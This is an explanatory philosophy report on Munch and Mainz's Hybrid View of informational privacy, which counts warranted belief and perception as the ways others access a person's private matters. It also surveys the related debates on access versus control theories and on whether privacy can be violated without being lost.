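# Mainz and Munch's hybrid view of privacy: perception, belief and inference

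## What is privacy, and what does it mean to access someone's personal matters?

In *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, published in *The Journal of Ethics*, Lauritz Munch and Jakob Mainz (2023) argue that there are two ways to access another person's private matters: forming a well-supported belief about them or perceiving them. On their account, which they call the Hybrid View, a person has privacy only while others do neither. "Hybrid" refers to the combination of belief and perception, not to a blend of the two older families of theory, which explain privacy by access and by control.

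Scholars usually trace the modern debate to 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, reacting to the spread of newspapers and photography, argued for a right "to be let alone". The word "privacy" has since gained another meaning. In *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the US Supreme Court cited privacy in overturning the convictions of two people who had given married couples information about contraception, and *Roe v. Wade* extended the idea to abortion. Many theorists think this use confuses privacy with liberty. Munch and Mainz write only about informational privacy, which concerns what other people find out about someone. Even this narrower concept has no agreed definition, and in his doctoral thesis, *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, Mainz (2021) calls the literature "a mess".

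In this report, the subject is the person whose privacy is at stake, and the observer is the person who may learn or perceive something about them. Privacy is a relation between the subject, the observer and a particular matter. The philosopher Martijn Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, gives the example of John, who has spent time in prison and wants to hide this from certain people, such as new friends, but not from everyone. We can't say whether John has privacy without specifying about what and from whom.

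### Having privacy and having a right to it

The condition of privacy is a state a person can be in, like being alone or being in debt. The right to privacy is a moral claim on other people. A loss of privacy is a change in the condition that leaves the person with less privacy than before, whether or not anyone did wrong. A violation of privacy is a wrong done to the person, usually a breach of the right.

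A person can lose privacy without anyone violating it. Mainz holds that someone who willingly tells a friend a secret then has less privacy with respect to that friend, and that the friend has obviously not wronged anybody by listening. Some control theorists deny that this is a loss of privacy, but accidental cases are less disputed. Suppose a hospital letter goes to the wrong house, and a neighbour opens it in good faith and learns of the patient's diagnosis. The patient has lost some privacy, but it is hard to find anyone to blame.

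The Hybrid View defines only the condition of privacy, so calling something a loss of privacy does not imply that anyone did wrong. Some theorists reject this neutrality. Julie Inness, for example, treats privacy as an inherently moral notion. Mainz keeps the definition neutral because people can sensibly talk of having less privacy without complaining about it.

Munch and Mainz assume that every violation of the right to privacy involves a loss of privacy, though not the reverse, because otherwise it is unclear why the wrong would be a violation of *privacy* in particular. The philosopher Klemens Kappel denies that every violation involves a loss, and Munch has since argued against the assumption himself in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*.

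### The neighbour with the X-ray device

Most of the relevant theories of privacy are either access accounts or control accounts. On the access account, a subject has privacy to the extent that others do not actually access their personal matters. On the control account, privacy is control over personal information or over other people's access to it. Charles Fried, an early control theorist, imagined a man alone on a desert island. Fried found it ironic to speak of this man's privacy, because the man has no power to grant or refuse anyone access. An access theorist has to say that the man has complete privacy, since no one accesses his personal matters.

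The best-known case on the other side comes from a footnote in Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 article "The Right to Privacy". Thomson imagines a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The subject can no longer stop the neighbour from looking by going home and closing the doors, and so has lost control over who can see them. But the neighbour has not yet aimed the device at the house. In Thomson's view, only "the actual looking" violates the subject's right to privacy, and "the acquisition of power to look" does not. William Parent later used the same device to make a point about the condition of privacy rather than the right. In his version, the observer aims the device at the subject's home and then refuses to use it.

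On the access account, the subject has lost no privacy, because the observer has accessed nothing. The control account seems to imply that the subject lost privacy the moment the device was ready, even though nobody has seen anything. Critics of the control account think this is plainly wrong, and they have a point, because the subject is in danger of losing privacy but has not yet lost it.

Leonhard Menges, who defends the control account, agrees with the critics about the case but not about what follows from it. In *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, Menges (2020) argues that the objection works only if control means effective choice, the power to settle whether others find something out. He introduces another kind of control with an example from John Locke. A man is in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, and he freely decides to stay. He doesn't know that the only door is locked.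 He never had an effective choice between staying and leaving, yet in an important sense his staying was up to him.

Menges calls this source control and applies it to privacy. A subject has privacy about some information if, whenever that information flows, the subject is the right kind of source of the flow. While the X-ray device is idle, no information flows, so the condition holds and the subject keeps their privacy. Once the neighbour looks, information flows without the subject's involvement, and the subject loses privacy.

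The reply works, but it depends heavily on the phrase "the right kind of source", which Mainz complains that Menges leaves badly underspecified. In *Three Control Views on Privacy*, Menges points to candidates from the debate about free will, such as a flow grounded in the subject's own desires, cares and beliefs, but he leaves the details open. He also argues there that the older notion of control as choice can handle the X-ray case. He builds on Inness's suggestion that people keep the relevant control until somebody actually gains access or until they have to resort to emergency measures, like hiding under the bed from a Peeping Tom. He still rejects the choice version for other reasons.

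Once source control is taken into account, the two camps no longer disagree about the X-ray device, but they still disagree about a secret told to a friend. Parent used such cases against control theorists, arguing that a person who freely tells a friend everything exercises control but gives up privacy by doing so. Control theorists usually replied that the teller does lose control, since the friend may repeat the secret. David Matheson blocked that reply with a case in which the teller is so intimidating that the friend would never repeat the secret without permission, and the teller can even erase the friend's memory at will. The teller therefore controls everything that happens to the secret, even though the friend knows it.

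Menges denies that the teller loses any privacy. In Inness's terms, the teller has brought the friend into a private realm, and this does not make the realm smaller. Menges also cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who spoke about his depression in a public lecture. Menges says that Railton gave up secrecy, but that it is far from obvious that he gave up privacy. The case is different for people who reveal their secrets under a truth drug, because the drug takes away their control.

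Intuitions differ here, and Menges admits that much depends on whether privacy is more like intimacy, which people can share without losing it, or more like secrecy, which is lost when shared. But if privacy is always privacy from someone about something, his answer is hard to accept. Although the teller may have kept something valuable in the friendship, they no longer have privacy from this friend about the secret.

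One can also combine an access account of the condition of privacy with a control account of the right to privacy. Mainz and Rasmus Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, defended a control account of the right, while Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, defended an access account of the condition. Björn Lundgren (2020), in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control*, argues that this combination cannot work because privacy is the object of the right to privacy, so if control does not define privacy, it cannot define the right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, reply with the example of a stolen car. The thief possesses the car but has no right to control it, while the owner has that right without possessing the car. They conclude that a right to possess something can be a right of control even though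 possession itself is not control.

### Access as belief

We need an account of access whether privacy is a matter of access or of control. Access theorists define privacy as the absence of access, so if the notion of access is unclear, their notion of privacy is too. Many control theorists speak of control *over access*, so they also need to explain what access is. Beate Rössler, a prominent control theorist, explains it as control over what other people can know about oneself. If someone can access a person's matters without gaining new knowledge, her definition misses that kind of access. Munch and Mainz therefore offer their view to both camps. Access theorists can read it as an account of privacy, and control theorists can read it as an account of one ingredient of privacy.

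Access here means actual access. Some theorists have said instead that a subject has privacy as long as there are extraordinary limits on the observer's ability to find things out. Parent also had a counterexample to this view. An observer taps the subject's phone and overhears intimate conversations, but he has to get a judge's permission before he listens. The subject has lost privacy despite this limit.

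The common view is that an observer actually accesses someone's personal matters by coming to believe something about them on good grounds. Munch and Mainz call this the Belief-Based View. On this view, a subject has privacy about a proposition, with respect to an observer, if and only if the observer lacks an epistemically warranted belief in that proposition. A warranted belief is one with adequate support, such as good evidence or reliable testimony. Munch and Mainz limit the definition to "relevant" propositions, because not everything true of a person is a private matter, and do not try to say which ones qualify.

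Mainz and Munch's example in favour of the Belief-Based View is a case they call Testimony, in which a third person tells the observer that the subject has a mental illness. The observer had no such belief before and now has a justified one. The subject has lost privacy about the illness with respect to this observer, and the Belief-Based View explains both what changed and when. It also explains why the testimony would not have reduced the subject's privacy about the illness if the observer had already known.

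Philosophers disagree about how good the belief has to be. In Matheson's 2007 version, which is the simplest, the subject has privacy about a personal fact exactly when the observer does not know it. Parent's earlier version also requires knowledge but counts only *undocumented* knowledge, so facts on the public record fall outside privacy altogether. That restriction looks like a mistake. Judith Wagner DeCew describes the divorce of Margaret Heckler, a former member of Congress, whose husband made a claim about the couple's sex life in open court. Reporters could already hear it there, but the coverage that followed clearly left Heckler with less privacy. Matheson's version can explain this loss, because many more people came to know.

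Blaauw and Kappel object that Matheson is too strict in requiring knowledge for a loss of privacy. Blaauw gives an example, which he credits to Don Fallis, of a compulsive liar who for once tells the truth and reveals a friend's secret. The listener does not know the secret, because such an unreliable source cannot give him knowledge. But he now has a true belief about it, presumably with some justification, and the friend no longer has full privacy. Kappel argues more generally that knowledge and highly justified true belief are so similar that it is hard to believe only knowledge affects privacy.

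A true belief about someone is not enough to reduce their privacy. If someone believes that Blaauw killed his cat based only on a lucky guess, Blaauw loses no privacy, but he does if someone sees him do it. Blaauw thinks there is a scale between a guess and certainty, like a room that can be anywhere from pitch dark to fully lit. The stronger the observer's epistemic relation to the truth, the less privacy the subject has. Mainz accepts this and says privacy varies in three ways, with the number of people who have access, the number of things they have access to, and the strength of their epistemic relation to each.

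The 2023 article sets degrees aside for simplicity and leaves the standard of warrant open, which it can do because it argues against every version at once. But the standard must be lenient enough to include what the listener picked up from the liar and strict enough to exclude the guess about the cat. Munch and Mainz also leave open whether privacy requires truth. Blaauw thinks a person can have privacy only about truths. If a man tries to hide that his father was a murderer, but his father wasn't one, he only thinks he is keeping something private. Anita Allen holds that people can lose privacy about falsehoods too.

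Munch and Mainz say that most writers on privacy, including Ruth Gavison, accept some form of the Belief-Based View, often without stating it. Including Gavison is a stretch, because in 1980 she listed three things that make a person accessible to others: how much they know about the person, how much physical access they have, and how much attention they pay. Only the first is a matter of belief. Richard Parker's 1974 control theory is even further from the Belief-Based View, since it defines privacy as control over who can see, hear, touch, smell or taste us. In Testimony the observer does not perceive the subject in any of these ways, which is part of why belief looks sufficient there.

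## Can privacy be lost when nobody forms a belief?

On the Belief-Based View, a subject loses privacy only when an observer forms a well-supported belief about them. Munch and Mainz argue against this with a case they call Defeat. An observer X-rays the subject's safe and sees a nude photo of her inside. But he is drunk and knows from experience that he tends to hallucinate when drunk, so he dismisses the photo as a hallucination. In fact, he is seeing the photo accurately.

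It seems clear that the subject has lost privacy about what she looks like naked. Yet the observer has no belief about that, and doesn't even believe that there is a photo in the safe. Since the observer has no belief, and so no warranted belief, the Belief-Based View implies that the subject has as much privacy as before.

Some of the intuition may come from what the observer could find out later. When he sobers up, he might discover that he wasn't hallucinating, and then he could learn a good deal about her from what he remembers. To rule this out, we can imagine that he passes out and remembers nothing. She still seems to have had less privacy while he was looking.

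The idea behind the case comes from Don Fallis, who argued in 2013 that people can lose privacy even if nobody forms a belief. In one of his examples, Cliff tells Sam that Norm has a tattoo on his behind, and Sam "cannot believe his ears". Laura Hernández (2025), in *The Epistemology of Privacy*, objects that this is a figure of speech, and that people who can't believe their ears usually do believe what they heard. That is a fair criticism of the example, but the observer in Defeat has a serious reason to dismiss what he sees. Fallis also remarked in passing that perceiving something is enough to reduce someone's privacy, and Munch and Mainz made this half of their definition.

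Hernández resists such cases in another way. She discusses an observer who looks at someone's personal picture every night for a year, long after he has stopped learning anything from it. She agrees that the person keeps losing privacy, but thinks it is privacy over personal space, not information. One could say the same about Defeat, but a photograph records what someone looks like, and that hardly seems to make it part of her space. Even if we accept the reply, we would still be granting that a person can lose privacy to someone who forms no belief. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of privacy she loses.

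### Adding justification to belief

Seeing something normally gives a person good reason to believe it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who sees a ripe lemon and reasonably believes that a lemon is there. So perhaps the observer in Defeat had good reason to believe the photo was there, although he didn't believe it, and perhaps having that reason is enough for a loss of privacy. A reviewer suggested this repair to Munch and Mainz, who call it the Belief and Justification-Based View. On this view, the subject has privacy about something if and only if the observer neither believes it nor has justification for believing it.

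Philosophers distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief has doxastic justification when someone holds it on good grounds. Someone has propositional justification for a belief when their evidence supports it, whether or not they have drawn the conclusion. A detective who has all the clues but hasn't yet put them together has propositional justification for believing that the butler did it. The observer in Defeat doesn't believe the photo, so he can't have doxastic justification for believing it, and the repair depends on propositional justification.

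If the observer had hallucinated once, years ago, and wrongly concluded that he could never trust his eyes after a drink, his evidence would still support believing in the photo, and the repaired view would correctly imply a loss of privacy. But Munch and Mainz stipulate that he has extremely compelling but misleading evidence that he is hallucinating. Someone with such evidence shouldn't trust their senses, even if their senses are working. Epistemologists call this evidence a defeater, because it cancels the justification that the experience would otherwise provide. The observer therefore has neither kind of justification, and the repaired view also fails to explain why the subject has lost privacy.

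The repaired view has another problem. Since belief alone is enough for a loss, a man who has a vivid dream about the subject and wakes up believing something true about her has reduced her privacy. But the view also has an advantage, which Munch and Mainz acknowledge. Suppose an observer learns a secret, later gets misleading evidence that his informant was lying, and goes on believing the secret anyway. His belief is no longer warranted, so the Belief-Based View and the Hybrid View both have the odd implication that the subject now has her privacy back.

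### Does the observer believe his eyes after all?

One might instead argue that the observer does believe the photo is there, but perhaps also has a conflicting belief that he is hallucinating. The philosopher Alex Byrne holds that having an experience always involves believing what one experiences. The usual objection is that people can recognize illusions. For example, spots on a page can appear to move even though the viewer knows that they don't. Byrne replies, following David Armstrong, that the viewer does believe the spots are moving, but that a stronger belief inhibits this one. He suggests that some animals can't help believing their senses, and that humans have the same kind of experience but also have a mechanism for inhibiting the beliefs.

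Jake Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, defends a related view with an example much like Defeat. Leah is looking at a green square and comes to think that she is hallucinating. Quilty-Dunn argues that her belief in the square persists, because the senses produce such beliefs automatically, without a check against everything else she thinks. She doesn't endorse the belief, so it doesn't govern what she says. He also proposes testing whether people who know about an illusion are slower to reject what it shows them than people who aren't looking at it. If they are, this would suggest that they have a lingering belief to overcome.

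Munch and Mainz answer only that this reading presupposes a non-standard account of belief. It does, and Byrne admits that almost everyone rejects his theory, but that doesn't make it false. A better answer is that the Belief-Based View requires a *warranted* belief. If the drunk observer has a suppressed belief in the photo, he holds it despite strong evidence that he is hallucinating, and it is hard to see how it could be warranted. The reading does rescue the repaired view, on which any belief is enough for a loss of privacy, but only for someone willing to count the dreamer's case as a loss too.

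### What counts as perceiving

If neither belief nor justification explains the loss of privacy in Defeat, perception is the obvious candidate. Munch and Mainz rely on one feature of perception, stimulus-dependence, which they take from the philosopher Jacob Beck, without offering a full theory of perception. An external stimulus causes a perceptual state, and the state lasts only as long as the stimulus is present. When someone sees a bird, the bird causes the visual experience, which stops when the person looks away. The belief that there is a bird usually remains, as does the justification for it, so perceiving something is different from believing it or having reason to believe it. The drunk observer perceives the photo for as long as he looks at it, whatever he believes about it.

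An awkward consequence is that the subject regains her privacy once the observer looks away, even if he remembers the photo vividly, because he no longer perceives it and still doesn't believe it is real. A defender of the view could accept this and add that she will lose privacy again if the observer ever realises that the memory is genuine.

Perceiving doesn't require paying attention, so Munch and Mainz differ from Gavison, who counted attention as a way of losing privacy in its own right. But perceiving takes more than the stimulation of a sense organ. Munch and Mainz think no one would lose privacy if somebody grew free-standing optic nerves and placed them where private photos would stimulate them. They also count only accurate perception, because their topic is informational privacy. Someone who seems to hear a child crying when there is no child hasn't gained information about any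 child. The observer in Defeat does perceive accurately, since he is wrong about his own senses but sees what is really in the safe.

Munch and Mainz consider a sleepwalker who wanders into the subject's room and "sees" the subject's naked body. They say that the subject *perhaps* loses privacy, because the sleepwalker may be perceiving without awareness, and it is controversial whether that is really perception. They find some support for their view in this case, because if privacy depends on perception, we should expect doubt about whether the sleepwalker perceives anything to lead to doubt about whether the subject loses privacy.

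"Perhaps" is a good enough reply to a counterexample, because a definition can be as vague as the words in it, and a borderline case of perceiving should be a borderline case of losing privacy. The supporting argument is weaker. It is just as unclear whether sleepwalkers form beliefs, so a defender of the Belief-Based View could argue in the same way.

Stimulus-dependence also seems to favour a firmer answer. The subject's body causes and sustains the sleepwalker's visual state, just as the bird does in the ordinary case. Byrne discusses an imaginary patient who can point to objects in the blind part of his visual field and attend to them without visually experiencing them, and he regards this as a bizarre case of unconscious seeing. If the sleepwalker sees in this sense, the subject has lost privacy. Munch and Mainz can avoid this conclusion because they claim only that paradigmatic perception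 matters, but they would then have to say whether perception must be conscious to affect privacy, and why.

### The definition

Perception can't explain every loss of privacy either. In Testimony, the observer never perceives the subject's illness. Munch and Mainz make the point with a case called Inferences, in which the observer learns two things about the subject, x and y, and correctly infers a third, z. He may have learned x and y through perception, but he doesn't perceive z. If privacy could be lost only through perception, the subject would have lost none about z.

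An example from Hernández shows how this might happen. A man tells a friend that he ate 3,500 calories yesterday. The friend, who has studied nutrition, knows that the man is 30 and sedentary and that the recommended intake for someone like him is around 2,500. The friend concludes that the man is very likely to develop cardiovascular disease. One day's eating is poor evidence for this, so the belief may not be warranted. But Hernández replaces the friend with a health insurer that uses data from a calorie-tracking app, and months of records would be much better evidence.

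On the Hybrid View, then, a subject has privacy about a matter, with respect to an observer, exactly when the observer has no warranted belief about it and doesn't perceive it. Written as a formula, with *p* for a proposition about the subject:

privacy(subject, *p*, observer) if and only if not warranted-belief(observer, *p*) and not perceives(observer, *p*)

The last part of the formula needs a loose reading. In ordinary English, someone who sees *that* there is a photo in the safe plausibly knows that there is, as Byrne notes about such phrases in general. The drunk observer sees the photo but doesn't know it is there, so he doesn't see *that* it is there. Munch and Mainz write that the observer must not be "in a perceptual state regarding p", which allows for this case but leaves open how to match what someone sees with a proposition.

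Munch and Mainz argue that their definition needs both conditions. The subject seems to lose privacy both in Defeat, where someone perceives without believing, and in Inferences, where someone believes without perceiving. They rely on intuition for the claim that these two conditions are enough. They admit they can't prove it, but they can't think of any other process that plausibly reduces informational privacy. They also allow that justification might matter independently, in which case the definition would need a third condition. A drawback of adding one is that the subject in Inferences would lose privacy about z as soon as the observer had enough evidence for it, even if he never put x and y together.

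There may be a counterexample in cases where an observer neither believes nor disbelieves something about the subject. Suppose he searches her rubbish and finds something that raises the probability that she is pregnant from one in a hundred to one in two. He doesn't believe that she is pregnant, and he hasn't perceived it, but she surely has less privacy about it than before. Munch and Mainz could reply that he now has a warranted belief in a different proposition, that she may well be pregnant. It seems more natural to say, with Blaauw, that privacy comes in degrees and that she has lost some of it about the pregnancy itself.

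### Must the belief be true?

The definition requires perception to be accurate, but it doesn't require a warranted belief to be true. Suppose a normally reliable friend lies to the observer, telling him that the subject has a mental illness. The observer's belief is warranted, so under the definition as written, the subject has lost privacy about an illness she doesn't have. Munch and Mainz left open whether the belief must be true. In later work, however, Munch lists their article among the accounts that treat privacy as the absence of epistemic access to some *fact*, which suggests that he understands their view as limited to truths.

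Alice Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, argues against limiting privacy loss to truths. She returns to Blaauw's example of John, whose mother made up a story that his father was a murderer and told it to him. Schneider imagines a visitor who opens a letter from the mother, reads the story and believes it. If people can lose privacy only about truths, the visitor hasn't reduced John's privacy about his father, but he has clearly wronged John. The wrong can't be defamation, because the visitor hasn't told anyone.

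Schneider takes seriously the possibility that the visitor only attempted to violate John's privacy, and failed because the story was false, but she finds this too weak. An employer who opens an employee's letter and reads a positive Covid result seems to commit the same wrong whether or not the test was accurate. It would also be strange if a hacker who read hundreds of medical records violated the privacy of only those patients whose diagnoses were correct. She would rather drop the truth requirement and ask only that the belief be warranted or rational, or perhaps that it come from an authentic source. This would exclude idle speculation, and it is very close to the Hybrid View's current belief condition.

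Hernández defends the requirement of truth. In Anita Allen's example, a stranger reads a diary full of fantasies and takes them for fact. Following Matheson, Hernández says the diarist loses privacy about her writing and imagination but not about the events she invented. One can treat the letters the same way. The visitor learns what John's mother told him, and the employer learns that the employee took a test and that it came back positive. Schneider accepts that these are losses of privacy but thinks the victims really mind something else.

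Falsehoods can even protect privacy. Hernández describes someone who fills her online profiles with invented details so that companies form a false picture of her. If the companies have good reason to believe the profiles, the Hybrid View, read literally, implies that she loses privacy with every convincing lie, which seems backwards.

On balance, it would be better to add to the definition that a subject can lose privacy only about truths. Schneider's cases are persuasive about wrongdoing, but they bear on the condition of privacy only if every violation of a person's privacy reduces it. She assumes this, as do Munch and Mainz in the 2023 article. Even on that assumption, the visitor and the employer learn true things, so the violation can involve a loss of privacy about those truths. The amendment would require very little change to Munch and Mainz's view, since the photo in Defeat is real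 and the observer in Inferences reaches the right conclusion.

### Controlling what other people believe

Control theorists who adopt the Hybrid View as their account of access have to explain how a person can control what other people believe. Munch and Mainz say the answer depends on the nature of justification. If justification depends only on the available evidence, she can control their beliefs by restricting that evidence, for instance by not publishing her diary. If it also depends on what goes on in the observer's mind, control is harder, because she can't control his mind and he can't generally change his beliefs to suit her.

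They suggest that control theorists should treat the control as indirect. People control the evidence, and through it they have some influence on what others believe. Privacy is then a rather crude form of control, as the control theorist Andrei Marmor already accepts.

Control theorists can accommodate the perception condition more easily, because people can often control fairly directly what others see and hear. They can draw the curtains or lower their voices, although curtains would not stop someone with an X-ray device. Inference is much harder to control. The man who mentioned his calories chose to share that number, but he may not have known what a nutritionist could infer from it.

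## Can privacy be violated without being lost?

Munch and Mainz's second argument for including perception in the definition of privacy starts from a wrong rather than a loss. In a case they call Sequence, an observer X-rays the subject's safe and learns everything about its contents. After a while, still knowing what is inside, he X-rays it again. He seems to wrong her both times, and both wrongs seem to violate her privacy.

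The argument has three premises:

1. The second look violates the subject's privacy.
2. Every violation of privacy involves a loss of privacy.
3. The observer forms no new beliefs during the second look.

The first two premises imply that the subject loses privacy during the second look, and the third implies that this loss can't be due to a new belief. The observer does perceive the contents again, so Munch and Mainz conclude that perception reduces her privacy. They add that new justification can't explain the loss either. The observer kept his justification after the first look, so the second look adds a trivial amount at most, and the violation doesn't seem trivial.

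This argument has a gap. Between the two looks, the observer still has his warranted beliefs, so on the Hybrid View the subject already has no privacy from him about the contents, and it is unclear how she could lose any more. The argument works only if privacy comes in degrees and she has less of it when he both knows about the contents and sees them than when he only knows about them. Munch and Mainz hint at this when they say that "full" privacy requires the absence of both, but then they can't set degrees of privacy aside here.

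### Does the second look add a belief?

The philosopher Steven Davis has argued that repeated looks produce new beliefs, because a belief can include a time. After the first look, the observer believes that there are letters in the safe on Monday, and after the second, he believes that there are letters in it on Friday. If Davis is right, the third premise is false, and the Belief-Based View can explain the second violation.

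Munch and Mainz reply that the observer may already have had the later belief before the second look. Suppose only a few minutes pass between the looks, the subject is away on holiday, and the safe is very hard to break into. After the first look, the observer can reasonably believe that the contents will be the same a few minutes later, and the second look only confirms this. He would be surprised to find something different, which suggests that he already had a belief about what he would see.

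This answers Davis, but a defender of the Belief-Based View who accepts degrees of privacy loss could say that the second look makes the observer slightly more certain. That would be a tiny loss of privacy, and the second premise requires only *some* loss. The wrong could still be serious for another reason, such as the observer's contempt for the subject's wishes.

The other reply to Davis is more helpful here. Suppose the observer has stolen a pornographic picture of the subject and studied it until he has nothing left to learn from it. He puts it face down on the table and comes to believe that it is now lying face down. Then he turns it over and looks at it again. Looking at the back of the picture is clearly not as wrong as looking at the front, even though he updates his beliefs about the present moment in both cases, so these updates can't be what matters. The obvious difference is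 that he sees her body only when the picture is face up.

The example may exaggerate the importance of perception, because looking at a sexual picture of someone without their consent is arguably a sexual wrong as well as a violation of privacy. We can remove this complication by replacing the picture with a stolen blood test result that the observer knows by heart. Reading it again still seems worse than looking at the blank side of the paper, but only slightly. So perception probably matters to privacy, though less than the picture example suggests.

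### Denying that a violation requires a loss

Kappel's view allows us to reject the second premise instead. The second look could then be a violation without a loss. Kappel thinks that whether the subject has lost privacy depends on what the observer ends up knowing or justifiably believing, while whether he has wronged her depends on how he went about finding out.

In Kappel's main example, which Schneider discusses, a man breaks into the house of his neighbour, Adam, and reads a letter in German, a language he doesn't understand well. He concludes that Adam belongs to a neo-Nazi party, when in fact the letter rejects Adam's application to join. Kappel says that the intruder has violated Adam's privacy, but that Adam hasn't lost any, because the belief is false. However, the intruder presumably also learns, correctly, that Adam has been in contact with the party, so the example isn't purely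 a case of violation without loss.

Munch and Mainz object that Kappel incurs a "theoretical debt". If Adam lost no privacy, Kappel has to explain why the intruder's wrong is a violation of privacy and not just trespass or burglary. They support this with Lundgren's claim in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control* that privacy is the object of the right to privacy. Schneider also finds it unclear what Kappel's broader right is supposed to protect.

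It is fair to ask Kappel for an explanation, but Lundgren's claim doesn't imply that every violation involves a loss. A right can exist to protect something and still forbid acts that leave it intact. Lundgren thinks both that privacy is the object of the right and that people can violate the right merely by putting someone's privacy at risk. If these views are consistent, Munch and Mainz need a further argument for their second premise.

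### The camera nobody watches

Munch has since given up the premise. His paper in the journal *Analysis* (2024, according to OpenAlex) relies on two cases. In the first, an observer secretly installs a camera in the subject's house and it records her, but he never looks at the footage. In the second, an observer reads the subject's diary but reasons so badly that he forms only false beliefs about her. Munch thinks both observers violate the subject's right to privacy.

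Munch assumes that privacy is the absence of knowledge or rational belief about some fact, a definition that leaves out perception. On that assumption, neither subject has lost any privacy, since the first observer has learned nothing and the second has learned nothing true. Explaining how privacy can be violated without being lost is what Munch calls the alignment challenge.

The most important real example is mass surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet and phone data on a huge scale. The philosopher Kevin Macnish pointed out that the agency didn't look at most of the information it collected. He concluded that it mostly hadn't violated people's right to privacy, although it may have wronged them in some other way. Menges explains that control theorists can resist this conclusion by saying that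 the agency reduced people's privacy just by having the information readily available. Munch wants to avoid adopting a control account of privacy but still allow that the NSA violated people's rights.

### Risk and robust privacy

Lundgren and Carissa Véliz had already offered access theorists ways to do this. In *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, Lundgren (2021) imagines a prisoner whose cell has a hatch that someone else controls. Even if nobody ever opens the hatch, it can seem that the prisoner's right to privacy has been violated. He also imagines a hacker who disables the security on a cloud service, so that anyone could read a customer's most personal files, though nobody does. Lundgren proposes that an observer violates a person's right to privacy if he accesses her private matters or puts them at risk of being accessed. Since almost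 anything we do might raise this risk slightly, he suggests counting only substantial increases.

Lundgren argues that if the hacker violated only other rights, such as property rights, it would be hard to explain why exposing sensitive files is different from exposing trivial ones. The same reasoning applies to Munch's camera. A hidden camera in the subject's bedroom is much worse than one in her empty garage, even if nobody watches either recording, and privacy is the natural explanation.

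Munch has two objections to the appeal to risk. First, it depends on the controversial claim that imposing a risk can violate rights in general. Second, a violation can occur when there is hardly any risk. If the diary reader reasons badly enough, he has almost no chance of learning anything true, yet he still violates the subject's right. But it is hard to imagine a reader who understands the sentences in a diary and doesn't even learn what the subject wrote. If he does learn this, her privacy was at considerable risk.

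Lundgren (2026), in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, responds that violations without loss aren't puzzling, because the same happens with other values and the rights that protect them. For example, if someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty, the stranger is unharmed, but it is natural to think the player has violated the stranger's rights. If this pattern is general, the generality of Lundgren's explanation is an advantage, and Munch's first objection is much weaker.

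Véliz argues that the right to privacy is a right to *robust* privacy. She borrows the idea of a robust good from Philip Pettit, who uses love as an example. Someone who would stop caring about you if your looks changed doesn't really love you now. Similarly, Véliz thinks the observer must be someone who would still leave the subject's privacy alone if circumstances were slightly different. He violates her right if he secures a position from which he can invade her privacy and intends to do so, whether now, later or only if circumstances change. For example, a friend violates it if he takes her diary in case he ever feels like reading it. Véliz also calls her account "hybrid", but it combines an access account of privacy with a right to robust privacy, rather than belief with perception.

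Véliz's account explains the unwatched camera well, since the observer needs only to press play. Munch objects that it also counts too many acts as violations. Suppose an observer buys an X-ray device in order to spy on the subject, but never uses it. On Véliz's account, the observer has violated the subject's right to privacy, because she intended to invade it and put herself in a position to do so easily. Munch agrees with Thomson that the violation begins only when someone uses the device. He admits that this may seem question-begging, because Véliz has a broader conception of rights and could accept the result.

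Schneider provides some independent support for Munch's objection. Pettit treats love and friendship as valuable things we should pursue, but a person who fails to love someone robustly doesn't violate a right to be loved. Likewise, it could be good to give people robust privacy even if they have no right to it. Hernández defends Véliz's account against Munch, although she thinks it needs an addition to cover the misuse of information that someone already has.

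### Violations as inquiry

Munch begins his own proposal by observing that knowing something is a state, whereas people violate rights by doing things. People gain knowledge by inquiring, so he proposes that every act that violates the right to privacy is an instance of inquiry. On this view, the right is a means of protecting privacy. People lose privacy when others gain knowledge about them, and the right protects them against some of the activities that lead to that knowledge.

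Drawing on the epistemologist Jane Friedman, Munch sets out two conditions for inquiry. The inquirer must have an attitude directed at answering a question, such as curiosity or wondering, so a man who looks up at the sky to stretch his neck isn't inquiring into the weather. The inquirer must also take steps towards an answer, which can include searching for books in a library or asking a friend, as well as weighing evidence and drawing inferences.

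Inquiry doesn't have to succeed or even finish. The observer with the camera started to gather evidence but stopped before looking at it. The diary reader finished but reached the wrong answers. The NSA gathered evidence about people too, and Munch thinks that a group can inquire as an individual can. The observer who buys an X-ray device has only acquired the means to inquire, so she hasn't violated anyone's right to privacy yet.

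This is a necessary condition for a violation, not a full theory of the right. Most inquiry is harmless, and Munch relies on other moral considerations to determine which inquiry is wrong. So his account helps explain why the wrong done with a hidden camera is about privacy, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular government programme was wrong.

Andrei Marmor gives an example that doesn't fit the original proposal. Bob is playing with a new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. He isn't trying to find anything out, but Marmor thinks he inadvertently violates Mary's right to privacy. Munch accepts this and amends his account so that a violation need only involve steps that *could* form part of an inquiry, whether or not the person taking them has a question in mind. He compares this with criminal law, which treats intentional and negligent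 killing as two forms of the same kind of wrong.

The amendment is reasonable, but it makes it harder to distinguish inquiring from acquiring the means to inquire. Buying an X-ray device could also be part of an inquiry, much as a trip to the library could. Munch answers that inquiry starts with gathering evidence, and the device gathers none until someone turns it on. This implies that an observer who hides a camera in the subject's bedroom hasn't violated her right to privacy until he switches it on. Some people will accept that, but it is less obvious than Thomson's verdict about the neighbour.

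Neither Munch nor Lundgren discusses a hidden camera that is broken and records nothing, but their accounts seem to have different implications for it. If the observer doesn't know the camera is broken, he is still taking steps to find out about the subject, so Munch could say that he violates her right. An account based on risk seems to imply that he doesn't, because there was never any risk that someone would see her through the camera. It seems most natural to say that he tried to violate her privacy and failed, which slightly favours the appeal to risk.

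### Comparing the two papers

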